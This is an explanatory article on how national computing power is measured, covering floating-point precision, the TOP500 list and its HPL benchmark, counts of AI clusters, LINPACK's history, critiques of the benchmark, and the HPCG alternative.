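# Measuring national computing power, from the TOP500 list to counts of AI clusters

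## What has to be decided before a nation's computing power can be measured?

A nation's computing power is the amount of calculation its computers can do in a given time. Governments care about it because fast computers forecast the weather and run simulations that replace nuclear tests, and because training and running AI takes very large numbers of chips. Since 1993, the usual evidence has been a country's place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranked by speed on one linear algebra test. But companies own most of the machines that train and run AI and rarely submit them to the list, so researchers and some governments have begun to count AI chips and clusters instead. The two approaches can rank the same countries differently, mostly because of decisions made before the counting starts.

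### Operations, bits and speed

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with some bits holding the significant digits and the rest the exponent. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers, and a computer's speed is the number of these operations it does per second (FLOP/s). A teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflop/s 10^15 and an exaflop/s 10^18.

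A figure in FLOP/s means little without knowing how many bits each number takes up. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the unit for 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. A 16-bit number carries about three, and an 8-bit number barely more than one. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare the choice of precision to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Shorter numbers take less memory and less work, so chips process them faster.

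AI consists mostly of matrix multiplications that lose little accuracy when numbers are stored with fewer digits, while many scientific simulations need the extra digits for their results to be valid (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, 2024). AI developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and have since been moving to 8.

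The difference in speed is large. The H100 is an AI chip from NVIDIA that by mid-2024 supplied more than half of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. It can reach 67 teraflop/s at 64 bits, about 989 at 16 bits and about 1,979 at 8 bits. (The specification sheet from NVIDIA gives figures twice as high for the two lower precisions, because it assumes that the chip can skip zeros in half of the data. Anyone adding up national totals from such sheets has to notice this.)

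A machine's 16-bit speed can no longer be guessed from its 64-bit speed. On NVIDIA's V100, an older chip, 16-bit arithmetic ran 16 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic; on the later B200 the ratio is 56. A newer rack of 72 chips, the GB300 NVL72, reaches only 100 teraflop/s at 64 bits, according to NVIDIA, or about 1.4 per chip. Its 16-bit speed, after halving for the skipped zeros, is 180 petaflop/s, 1,800 times its 64-bit speed. Software can partly make up for the missing 64-bit circuits by combining many low-precision operations into 64-bit results, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) describes this emulation as NVIDIA's official route to 64-bit matrix performance. In preliminary tests on a B200, Dongarra and colleagues solved linear equations at 68.4 teraflop/s by emulation, against 34.5 with the chip's own 64-bit units. A chip's 64-bit speed can therefore depend on whether emulation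 is counted.

Every machine also has a theoretical speed and a measured one. The theoretical peak, or Rpeak, is the number of operations per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) gives the example of an Intel Pentium III that completed one operation per cycle and ran at 750 million cycles per second, so its peak was 750 million FLOP/s. On a small system of linear equations, it reached 138 million FLOP/s, or 18% of its peak. Measured speed gets closer to the peak on much larger problems, with software tuned to the machine. The TOP500 uses a test of this kind, High-Performance LINPACK (HPL), and calls the result Rmax.

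The choice between theoretical and measured speed can decide which machine ranks first. El Capitan, an American government machine, has a theoretical peak of 2,821 petaflop/s and measured 1,809 in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) edition. China's LineShine has a lower peak, 2,736, but reached 2,198 on the test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine has been first in the ranking by measured speed since June 2026, though El Capitan would rank ahead of it by theoretical speed. Counts of AI clusters nearly always use theoretical speed because most clusters have no published test results. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a public database, multiplies the speed of one chip by the number of chips. This method overstates what clusters with slow networks or immature software can do.

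### Supercomputers, AI clusters and data centres

A supercomputer is a large number of processors on a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. An AI cluster also fits that description, but most of its arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for low-precision matrix multiplication. The categories overlap. El Capitan relies on accelerators and can run both simulations and AI, whereas Japan's Fugaku has no accelerators. A data centre is the building that houses the computers, with its power supply and cooling. It may hold several clusters, or only ordinary servers that handle email and web pages. One cluster may also fill several buildings.

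It is hard to say where one AI cluster ends and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues considered four boundaries: a single building, a single campus, a fixed distance of a few miles, and no distance limit, provided the chips can train a model together. Ideally, they would have counted any group of chips that can train a large model efficiently as one cluster, even across several campuses, as companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done. But applying that definition requires details of the network, which owners almost never publish. A fixed distance would have required exact locations, which they lacked for most clusters, and a single building would have split clusters that span several. They settled on the campus, although public reports seldom make clear where a campus ends.

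### Four choices

Measuring a nation's computing power requires deciding which machines to count, what work to time them on, which country to assign each one to, and how to account for machines that nobody reports.

To decide which machines count, the TOP500 sets a fixed number of places, while Pilz and colleagues set a minimum speed that changes over time. A system enters their dataset if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI cluster. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 chips of the same kind to qualify. Both rules leave out small machines, which understates the computing power of a country that has many of them. The result also depends on whether one adds up all the included machines or looks only at the biggest, as newspaper reports about "the world's most powerful supercomputer" do.

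How two machines compare can depend on the work being measured. Microsoft's Eagle and Fugaku score 560 and 440 petaflop/s on LINPACK, a 64-bit test, but Eagle's theoretical speed at 8 bits is almost seven times Fugaku's. LineShine ranked first on LINPACK but fourth on a test closer to AI work, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Comparisons also vary between kinds of AI work. NVIDIA's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but it runs some trained models about as well because its memory delivers data quickly. A country's total FLOP/s is a reasonable guide to its capacity to train models but a poor guide to its capacity to run them for users.

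Deciding which country to credit with a machine is partly a legal question. A government can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so two states may have a legal hold on the same chips. The usual practice, which the TOP500 follows, is to assign a machine to the country where it stands. Epoch AI's database also records the owner of the hardware, who may be neither the owner of the building nor the company that rents the machine, and lists the known users separately. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found that American companies operated 18% of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, but 48% by investment value. The 48% is a rough figure, because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and could identify no operator for projects worth 36%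 of the total. Still, it is too large to ignore when a government presents a new data centre as national capacity.

The remaining decision is how to count machines that nobody reports. By its own description, the TOP500 lists the most powerful systems "known to us", which in effect gives every other machine a speed of zero. Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that it held only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. Scaling up the known machines to match the estimated total assumes that the hidden machines are spread across owners and locations in the same proportions. That assumption fails at least for companies, since the dataset held about 43% of Meta's chips, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's.

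### Two invented countries

Suppose country A has one large government supercomputer, with a theoretical speed of 1,000 petaflop/s at 64 bits. It uses general-purpose processors whose speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, so it reaches 4,000 petaflop/s at 16 bits. Country B has ten private AI clusters of 5,000 H100s each. Each cluster reaches 335 petaflop/s at 64 bits and 4,945 at 16 bits. The owners have announced only two of the ten, so the visible share is 20%, the top of the range that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the real world.

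On the announced machines alone, A leads B at 64 bits, by 1,000 petaflop/s to 670. At 16 bits, B leads on the same machines by 9,890 to 4,000. Adding the eight unreported clusters raises B's 64-bit total to 3,350, so B also overtakes A on the kind of arithmetic for which A built its machine.

Counting each cluster toward its owner's country can reverse the result again. If a company from A owns six of the ten clusters in B, A leads B by 33,670 to 19,780 at 16-bit precision.

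| What one counts (petaflop/s, theoretical) | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced machines, 64-bit, by location | 1,000 | 670 | A |
| Announced machines, 16-bit, by location | 4,000 | 9,890 | B |
| All machines, 64-bit, by location | 1,000 | 3,350 | B |
| All machines, 16-bit, by location | 4,000 | 49,450 | B |
| All machines, 16-bit, by owner | 33,670 | 19,780 | A |
| Largest single machine, 64-bit | 1,000 | 335 | A |

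All of these rows are correct. A weather service in A would care about the 64-bit rows, and an AI company choosing where to train a model would care about 16-bit performance. The last row is the closest to what the top of the TOP500 shows, and A would rank ahead of B in it even if every owner in B submitted every cluster.

### Counting before 1993

The earliest regular statistics counted machines without timing them. From 1986 Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim published a yearly count of the world's vector supercomputers, machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. He broke the count down by manufacturer and country, which was informative enough for a while. According to TOP500's *Overall Development*, the world had just 187 of these machines in 1986, and the American company Cray Research had made 63% of them.

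*The Mannheim Supercomputer Statistics 1986-1992* (Meuer, 1994) is based mainly on data from manufacturers. Meuer recalls that he could check their figures in Europe and the United States, except at classified sites, but had no real chance of doing so in Japan. There he asked each company for figures on its own installations and its rivals', and averaged them.

By 1992 the total had grown to 530 machines. Over six years, Japan's share had risen from 19% to 41%, while the combined share of the United States and Canada had fallen from 53% to 33%. Most experts agreed that Japan dominated the field. In 1993 Meuer and his colleagues produced the first TOP500, which ranked machines by speed. To their "greatest surprise", the list showed the United States far ahead.

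Japanese manufacturers had sold many small entry-level models at home, and in a count of systems each one counted the same as the largest Cray. The smallest models had dropped out by the second TOP500 list, but a plain count would still hide large differences in speed. According to TOP500's *Worldwide Statistics*, the fastest machine on that list, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, ran at 124.5 gigaflop/s (billions of operations per second) and the slowest at 0.472, a ratio of more than 260 to 1. The United States had 48% of the systems and 60% of the total speed, while Japan had 21% of the systems and 24% of the speed.

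A computer's maker was also no longer a good guide to its power. Fujitsu's share of the count rose from 16% to 27% between 1986 and 1992, but its machines ranged from entry-level models to top machines. The count also left out powerful computers that were not vector machines from one of the big suppliers. Thinking Machines, an American firm that linked thousands of simple processors, had 86 systems in use by 1992. According to TOP500's *Worldwide Statistics 1986-1992* (1994), when the American manufacturer Control Data left the market in 1989, many of its customers seem to have bought "mini-supercomputers" from smaller firms such as Convex, and growth in the count slowed for two years. Some of that slowdown was probably due to customers moving to machines that Meuer did not count.

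## How does the TOP500 list rank supercomputers?

The test that Meuer and his colleagues adopted in 1993 came from LINPACK, a package of Fortran subroutines for solving systems of linear equations. Jack Dongarra, Cleve Moler, Pete Stewart and James Bunch worked out the package's contents over three summers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Nobody had designed the test to rank computers, and Dongarra and colleagues, in their 2002 history of it, call it "in some sense, an accident". It began as an appendix to the 1979 LINPACK manual, which listed how long 23 computers took to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, so someone with 500 equations could multiply a machine's listed time by 125.

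Dongarra maintained the table as a hobby. He said in Asian Scientist's *The View From The TOP500* (2018) that he added to it "whenever somebody came to Argonne and wanted to sell us a computer". By 2002 it covered more than 1,300 systems.

Anyone running the original test had to leave the code unchanged, even the comments. Only the compiler, which translates Fortran into machine instructions, could make it faster. Compilers seem to have mattered a lot, since TOP500's historical tables list the Cray-1 at 3.4 megaflop/s (millions of operations per second) in 1979 and 12 in 1983.

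A 100-by-100 matrix was a large problem for the memories of 1979, but it soon became too small to make full use of a fast machine. Dongarra therefore added a version with 1,000 equations, for which manufacturers could write their own solver, and later a version with no fixed size. In 1992 the NEC SX-3/44, a Japanese machine with a peak of 22 gigaflop/s, reached 13.4 gigaflop/s on 1,000 equations and 20.0 on 6,144. The TOP500 uses the version with no fixed size. Submitters may run any software that follows the rules, but most use HPL, a free program from 2000.

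### An HPL run, step by step

HPL solves the system Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of known coefficients, b is a column of n known numbers and x is a column of n unknowns. It uses elimination, the method schools teach for solving two equations. For example, to solve u + 2v = 5 and 4u + 2v = 8, it would put the second equation on top, because its coefficient of u is larger, and subtract a quarter of it from the other. This leaves 1.5v = 3, so v = 2, and substituting that into the top equation gives u = 1.

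Moving the largest coefficient to the top, called partial pivoting, keeps the program from dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The program stores the multipliers (here, one quarter) in a triangular matrix, L, and the simplified equations in another, U. Multiplying L by U gives back A with its rows reordered, which is why mathematicians call the procedure LU factorisation.

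On a supercomputer, HPL first fills A and b with random numbers. The matrix is dense, meaning almost none of its entries are zero, so the program can't skip any of the work. HPL divides the matrix into square blocks, usually between 32 and 256 columns wide, and assigns them to the processors in rotation. If each processor instead held one large section of the matrix, those with the first columns would soon run out of work, because elimination finishes with those columns first.

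The timer starts when every processor is ready. HPL first takes a panel, a strip of columns at the left edge of the matrix. In each column of the panel, it finds the largest entry, swaps that entry's row to the top and subtracts multiples of that row from the rows below. The processors that hold the panel send their results to the others, which use them to update the rest of the matrix. HPL then repeats these steps on the smaller remaining matrix until none is left. The updates are matrix multiplications and account for nearly all of the arithmetic. Because every processor has to wait for the panel results, HPL can start work on the next panel before the current update has finished.

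After processing the last panel, the program solves the triangular equations, starting with the last unknown. The timer then stops, and the official time is that of the slowest processor.

HPL then regenerates the original A and b, multiplies A by the x it has found and compares the result with b. The two never match exactly, because 64-bit numbers are rounded. The test is whether the mismatch is as small as rounding alone would make it, which the scaled residual measures:

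‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ · n · ε)

The double bars stand for the size of a vector or matrix, and ε is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 1.1 × 10^−16. For a correct solution, the scaled residual stays somewhere near 1 whatever the size of n. In a sample run of the original test, a raw mismatch of 7.4 × 10^−14 gives a scaled residual of 1.67. A value far above 100 suggests a wrong answer. A run entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding error is about 500 million times larger, would normally fail.

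The speed comes from a formula:

speed = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / time

The program eliminates the first unknown by updating (n − 1)² entries of the matrix, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. The second unknown takes (n − 2)² updates, and so on. These squares add up to about n³/3 updates, or 2n³/3 operations. Solving the triangular equations adds 2n². For 100 equations, 2n³/3 is 666,667, close to the 661,650 additions and multiplications that Dongarra and colleagues count in the factorisation.

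### Why faster algorithms are against the rules

The formula assigns the same number of operations to every submission with a given n, regardless of how many the program performed. This only works if nobody uses a method that needs fewer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found such a method for multiplying matrices. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, his method needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the number of operations from about n³ to about n^2.81.

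If a submitter used Strassen's method once, at the top level, and the extra additions took no time, the run would take seven eighths as long and the formula would give a speed 14% too high. A machine running at 90% of its theoretical peak would appear to run at an impossible 103%. TOP500 gives this distortion as its reason for the ban, and adds that Strassen's numerical errors can be 10 to 100 times larger. Someone who just wanted a solution might still prefer the faster method, but the list uses the equations only to compare how fast machines do arithmetic, so the ban makes sense.

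The current rules, as Dongarra and colleagues set them out, exclude two other shortcuts. One is to solve the system in low precision and then refine the answer until it is accurate to 64 bits. The residual check cannot catch this because the final answer is accurate, so a separate rule forbids it. This method has its own benchmark, HPL-MxP. The other shortcut is to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software with integer operations. The ban on emulation mentions only integers. Emulation with 8-bit floating-point numbers would probably violate the general requirement for "double precision" operations, but the wording could be clearer.

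### The four reported numbers

A full LINPACK entry has four figures. Rmax is the measured speed, and Rpeak is the theoretical peak, which TOP500 (2026) calculates from the processor's advertised clock rate. Nmax is the number of equations in the run that gave Rmax, and N½ is the number at which the machine ran at half of Rmax.

On a cluster of 64 Compaq processors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, HPL ran at 26.4 gigaflop/s with 5,000 equations, 45.0 with 10,000, 61.0 with 25,000 and 67.5 with 53,000. Rmax was therefore 67.5 gigaflop/s and Nmax was 53,000. N½ was 5,700, according to Dongarra and colleagues. A low N½ means that a machine reaches half of its Rmax on fairly small problems. Speed rises and then levels off as the number of equations, n, grows, because the amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the amount of data only with its square, so the processors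 spend less and less of their time waiting for data.

The list ranks machines only by Rmax, which depends on tuning as well as hardware. The people tuning the run choose the block width, how to arrange the processors and how to send panels between them. ASCI White, an American government machine, reached 4,938 gigaflop/s in 2000 and 7,226 in 2001, with the same number of processors and the same theoretical peak. The second run used a larger matrix, but the 46% gain must also have come partly from better software or settings.

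### A run with 25 million equations

Submitters normally choose the largest matrix that fits in memory, because it gives the best speed. TOP500 recommends filling about 80% of the memory and leaving the rest for the operating system and other needs.

For a current exascale machine, n is about 25 million. The matrix then has 6.25 × 10^14 entries of 8 bytes each, so it fills 5 petabytes (5 × 10^15 bytes). The first term of the formula, 2n³/3, gives 1.04 × 10^22 operations. The second, 2n², gives only 1.25 × 10^15, which is too small to matter. At 1.8 exaflop/s, the run takes about 5,800 seconds, or 1.6 hours.

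In the June 2026 list (Martin Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), El Capitan solved 24,768,000 equations (its Nmax), which would take 93 minutes at its measured speed. LineShine solved 37,647,359, which would take about four and a half hours at its own measured speed.

These runs are much longer than they used to be. The Numerical Wind Tunnel's 1993 result, with 31,920 equations, took about three minutes. If a new machine has 100 times the memory and speed of an old one, it can solve a system with 10 times as many equations. That takes 1,000 times as much work, so the run takes 10 times as long. A submission now also tests reliability, because a machine with millions of processor cores has to work for hours without a failure that ruins the run.

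### Who makes the list, and what they check

In 1992 Hans Meuer wanted to replace his count of vector machines. He tried measures based on processor counts, then decided to build the statistics on a detailed list of installed systems. In *Jack Dongarra on TOP500*, an interview with Sieslack, Dongarra recalls that Meuer persuaded him in early 1993 to contribute the LINPACK test. Erich Strohmaier was the third founder. The three had a trial version by May, based partly on Gunter Ahrendt's online list of powerful computing sites and David Kahaner's report on supercomputers in Japan.

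The first edition was an exercise for a small German conference in June 1993, and the second followed in November for the American supercomputing conference SC93. According to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains 1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*, the authors recognized the list's value when they compared the two editions. They have published a new edition every June and November since. Horst Simon had joined as a co-author by 2001, and the present authors are Martin Meuer, Strohmaier, Dongarra and Simon.

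On the first list, the fastest machine ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s and the one in 500th place at 422 megaflop/s. All 500 together came to 1.17 teraflop/s, which is about a sixtieth of what one H100 chip can do at 64 bits. (Asian Scientist mistakenly puts the Numerical Wind Tunnel, the leader of the second list, at the head of the first.)

The first two editions of the TOP500 list used data from tables by Ahrendt and Kahaner. Since then the list has relied on submissions from the sites that own the machines and the companies that build them. Submission is voluntary, which is one reason most large AI clusters are missing.

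The accuracy check is part of HPL, so it runs on the submitter's own machine. TOP500 promises "every attempt to verify the results" of the benchmark but warns that errors are bound to exist, and it encourages readers to run the programs themselves and report discrepancies. Only the owner can repeat the run on a machine like El Capitan, though the advice is reasonable for a workstation.

At least one figure on the current list seems not to have been checked. LineShine is the only one of the ten fastest machines with an entry for N½, and that entry, 29,880,729, is its Nmax divided by the cube root of 2, to the nearest whole number. A matrix of that size needs half as many operations as the full one, so whoever supplied the figure appears to have calculated the size at which the work halves instead of measuring the size at which the speed halves. The value is also oddly high, at 79% of Nmax,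 compared with 11% for the Compaq cluster and 37% for the Numerical Wind Tunnel. LineShine's rank does not depend on N½, and Rmax surely gets more attention.

### Why they chose LINPACK

Strohmaier (2021), in *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, explains why the list ranks the 500 fastest machines by their LINPACK scores. The founders wanted statistics about the supercomputer market, so they needed a definition of "supercomputer" that would not go out of date. A fixed threshold in FLOP/s would have been far too low within a few years, whereas "one of the 500 fastest" adjusts as machines improve. They also wanted a simple procedure with few rules, and a measured result, so that only working machines could count. A floating-point test suited the scientific computing of the early 1990s. Manufacturers were also more willing to publish LINPACK results because they could get high scores by optimising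 for the benchmark.

Above all, many machines already had a LINPACK result. Strohmaier estimates that LINPACK's coverage was at least two to three times that of any other test in both 1993 and 2021. The 1993 comparison is the stronger argument for using LINPACK, because the chance of a place on the TOP500 has since given people a reason to run it, which partly explains its wide coverage today.

Strohmaier also credits the test's long life to its adjustable size. A benchmark with a fixed problem has to be replaced when machines become too fast for it, and each replacement breaks the continuity of the results. LINPACK's problem can be made larger for faster machines, and the measured speed stays close to the best they can reach, so results from 1993 and 2026 are still comparable. Critics, who now include Dongarra himself, question how well those results predict performance on other kinds of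 work.

### More than thirty years of growth

The main benefit of keeping the same test is a long record of growth. The table gives Strohmaier's figures for the first list and for June 2021, figures for November 2026 from 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, and growth rates calculated from these figures.

| | June 1993 | June 2021 | November 2026 | Growth per year, 1993–2021 | Growth per year, 2021–2026 |
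|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 442 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 76% | 34% |
| 500th machine | 0.422 gigaflop/s | 1.52 petaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 71% | 12% |
| All 500 together | 1.17 teraflop/s | 2.8 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 69% | 43% |

The rise in speed came from adding processors as well as from better chips. Strohmaier's slides show a billionfold increase in LINPACK speed from the late 1970s to the list leader's 34 petaflop/s, while the number of processors in the fastest machine grew about a millionfold.

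Growth also slowed between 1993 and 2021, which the average for the period doesn't show. Strohmaier marks two breaks in the series, in June 2008 and June 2013. Before the first break, performance grew at a rate that would multiply it by 1,000 in 11 years. At the rate between the breaks, that would take 15 years, and at the rate after the second, 20 years. These rates are equivalent to annual growth of 87%, 58% and 41%. The total has grown by 43% a year since 2021, so the third rate has roughly continued.

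The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* traces the change in 2008 to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, transistors had needed less power as they shrank, so manufacturers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. When this stopped, new machines were less of an improvement, and owners had less reason to replace their old ones. In Strohmaier's data, the average system was 7.6 months old when growth was fast, and systems have become older since. Sites that bought less often on a steady budget could afford a bigger machine each time. Strohmaier argues that this kept total performance growing for a while even as chips improved more slowly, which would explain the second break in the series, five years after the first.

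Bigger and rarer purchases also concentrated the list's computing power in a few machines. In November 2026 the ten fastest supplied just over half of the combined speed of all 500. The total therefore depends heavily on a few government projects. The speed of the 500th machine, which has grown by only 12% a year since 2021, is a better guide to what ordinary computing centres are buying.

Reports on the list have described record low turnover more than once. The Next Platform (2015) described growth over the previous two years as the slowest ever, with far fewer replacements than usual. TOP500 (2020) counted the fewest new systems since the project began, and TOP500 (2026) announced another record low in November, with only 27 new systems. At that pace, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years.

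Dennard scaling ended too long ago to explain the latest drop on its own. The Next Platform suggested that growth also slowed in the years before exascale machines arrived because some buyers held on to their budgets until the new technology had proved itself. Five machines have now passed one exaflop/s, so that wait is over. 翁 reports that the list's organisers now point to AI, as they see more and more new hardware going into large AI clusters. If they are right, part of the recent slowdown is due to growth moving to machines the list does not record.

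## Does a high LINPACK score mean a useful computer?

When LINPACK became the standard test in the early 1990s, it ranked machines in much the same order as full-size scientific programs did. By 2013 its creator, Jack Dongarra, thought this was no longer true. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) called LINPACK's relevance to the performance of real applications "very low". Their main complaint was that HPL tests how fast a machine calculates and barely tests how fast it moves data.

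### Calculating and fetching

A processor must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. HPL spends nearly all its time multiplying blocks of a dense matrix, which takes many operations for each number fetched. Multiplying two blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, for example, takes 33.6 million operations on 131,072 numbers, or 256 operations per number. The next pair of blocks can arrive while the processor works on the current pair, so slow memory has little effect on the score.

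LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, shows how little a high HPL score depends on fast memory. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that each of its processors has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package, which comes to about 1.45 petabytes across 45,360 processors. The matrix in its HPL run filled 11.3 petabytes, so at least 87% of it must have been in slower memory at any moment. The machine still ran at 80% of its theoretical peak.

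Unlike LINPACK, many simulations use sparse matrices, in which nearly all entries are zero. To model air or a piece of metal, for example, a program divides it into small cells, and the equations link each cell only to the few around it. The program stores only the nonzero entries. When it multiplies the matrix by a column of numbers, it uses each stored entry once, for one multiplication and one addition. Each entry takes up 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, or 280 billion entries, so it does about 0.56 teraflop/s on this work, less than 1% of its 64-bit peak. Doubling the speed of its arithmetic units could nearly double its HPL score but would not speed up this calculation.

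Most real programs mix the two kinds of work. Dongarra and Heroux argue that accelerators made HPL a worse guide to how these programs perform, because they are far better than ordinary processors at dense arithmetic but have a much smaller advantage at the rest. Their example is Titan, an American machine that led the list in November 2012. It had 18,688 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), each with an ordinary processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA accelerator with its own 6 gigabytes. During the HPL run, all the data and all the floating-point arithmetic stayed on the accelerators, so 84% of Titan's memory held none of the matrix. Scientists who moved their programs to Titan, by contrast, typically ran everything on the ordinary processors at first and shifted parts of the calculation to the accelerators later.

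### Why Blue Waters stayed off the list

In the same month that Titan took first place, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois kept its new machine, Blue Waters, off the list. In *Top problems with the TOP500*, William Kramer (2012), a director of the project, announced that NCSA would never submit Blue Waters and that the National Science Foundation, which funded it, agreed. Classified and commercial machines had always been missing from the list, but *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500* (Trader, 2012), an interview with Kramer, describes this as the first time an open science machine had opted out in this way.

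NCSA had run the test. Its contract with the manufacturer, Cray, called for a set of benchmarks that included LINPACK. Kramer told Trader that the results were "very good" but declined to publish them.

Kramer's most detailed argument was about design. He wrote that, for the same money, NCSA could have given Blue Waters three to four times its theoretical speed by buying only accelerator nodes, very little memory and a tiny storage system. He was almost certain that this would have put it at the top of the list for quite a while. But many research teams could not have used it, because their programs did not yet run on large numbers of accelerators. Kramer added that other centres had made this trade to improve their rank, but he named none, so it is hard to tell how common it was. Dongarra and Heroux had the same worry, and Dongarra had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of his own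 test.

He also complained that a machine's rank depends mostly on how much its owner spent, and that the list gives no prices, so nobody can tell which machines are good value. This matters more to someone buying a computer than to someone measuring a country's computing power, who wants to know how much capacity the country has, whatever it paid.

Kramer also raised two problems with the list as a historical record. Some machines had appeared on it while still in the factory, months before any scientist could use them, and many government and industrial sites had left their machines off the list without saying so. He wanted the list to admit only machines in full service and to publish their memory, storage and cost. He also thought the tuning was a waste, because some centres had spent weeks or months on a LINPACK run and then thrown the work away.

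NCSA judged Blue Waters by its Sustained Petascale Performance test, which consisted of twelve combinations of programs and scientific problems from the teams that would use the machine. Blue Waters also had to solve six problems that the National Science Foundation had set at the start, each within a time limit. These programs read and wrote large files, which LINPACK does not, and the scientists kept any improvements made to them.

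A centre can use a test like this to check whether its machine suits its own users. Comparing countries this way is much harder, because the owners of a Japanese or Chinese machine have different programs and little reason to spend months adapting someone else's. This is the main argument for a single simple test. Dongarra and Heroux also wanted to keep HPL, because it provides a record of historical trends, works as a stress test for new machines, and can be understood by people outside the field.

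Kramer thought a broader test could also last. He told Trader that for about a decade everybody had run the eight programs of the NAS Parallel Benchmarks. NERSC, a computing centre of the US Department of Energy, had measured its machines with its own set of applications for fifteen years, and he saw "a strong disconnect" between those results and the TOP500's. NERSC's record is probably better for following one centre's successive machines. But it covers only the machines that NERSC tested, while every edition of the TOP500 since 1993 has listed 500 systems from many countries.

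### A benchmark for sparse equations

Dongarra and Heroux published their alternative, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), in June 2013, seven months after Kramer's column. HPCG also solves Ax = b, but with a sparse matrix like those in simulations. In the version now in use, the unknowns form a three-dimensional grid, and each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries, one for the cell itself and 26 for its neighbors.

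HPCG starts with a guess and improves it in rounds, instead of eliminating unknowns. Part of each round is a Gauss-Seidel sweep, which goes through the equations one at a time and solves each for its own unknown, using the latest values of the others. For example, the equations 4u + v = 6 and u + 3v = 7 have the solution u = 1 and v = 2. If both unknowns start at zero, the first equation gives u = 1.5, and the second then gives v = 1.83. Going through the equations in reverse order leaves v unchanged and moves u to 1.04, so one sweep forward and back brings both values fairly close to the solution.

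HPCG applies the sweep to the error that remains. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program takes the residual, r = b − Ax, which shows how far each equation is from balancing, and uses a sweep to turn it into a rough correction, z.
2. It adds a multiple of the previous round's direction to z. The result is a new direction, p, chosen so that this step does not undo the progress of earlier ones.
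3. It multiplies the matrix by p and works out how far to move:

α = (r · z) / (p · Ap)

4. It adds αp to x, subtracts αAp from r and starts again.

The dots in the formula stand for dot products, in which the program multiplies the matching entries of two columns and adds up the results. Each processor holds only part of each column, so every dot product combines contributions from all the processors, and α is not available until the last one arrives. The matrix multiplication also needs messages, but only between processors that hold neighbouring parts of the grid. HPCG therefore tests the network's handling of both machine-wide sums and messages between neighbours, as well as the memory.

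The matrix has a regular pattern that a programmer could use to avoid storing most of the values. Dongarra and Heroux's rules forbid this because the shortcut wouldn't work in simulations of irregular shapes, and because a test that allowed it would no longer measure how fast memory delivers data.

HPCG scores are tiny fractions of theoretical peak because, as with the H100, the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine reaches 22.0 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of its peak, and El Capitan reaches 17.4, or 0.6%. Fugaku reaches about 3% of its peak. Each of its processors has a peak of only 3.4 teraflop/s but can read about a terabyte of data per second, so at peak speed it can read six times as much data per operation as an H100.

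Ranking machines by HPCG instead of HPL changes the distances between them more than their order. El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9% faster on HPCG. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, led the HPCG ranking until El Capitan overtook it in June 2025, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). In the June 2026 results, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Fugaku third, compared with ninth on HPL, while Aurora, an American exascale machine, drops from fourth on HPL to sixth. CHIE-4, an AI machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, climbs the most of any machine in the HPCG top ten, from 21st on HPL to eighth, probably because its NVIDIA B200 chips have fast memory and relatively weak 64-bit arithmetic.

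Still, nine of the ten fastest machines on HPCG are among the twelve fastest on HPL, and the same two lead both lists. A machine can also be absent from the HPCG list because no result was submitted, as with JUPITER Booster, Europe's only exascale machine. The two tests give a similar rough idea of which countries have the biggest scientific computers.

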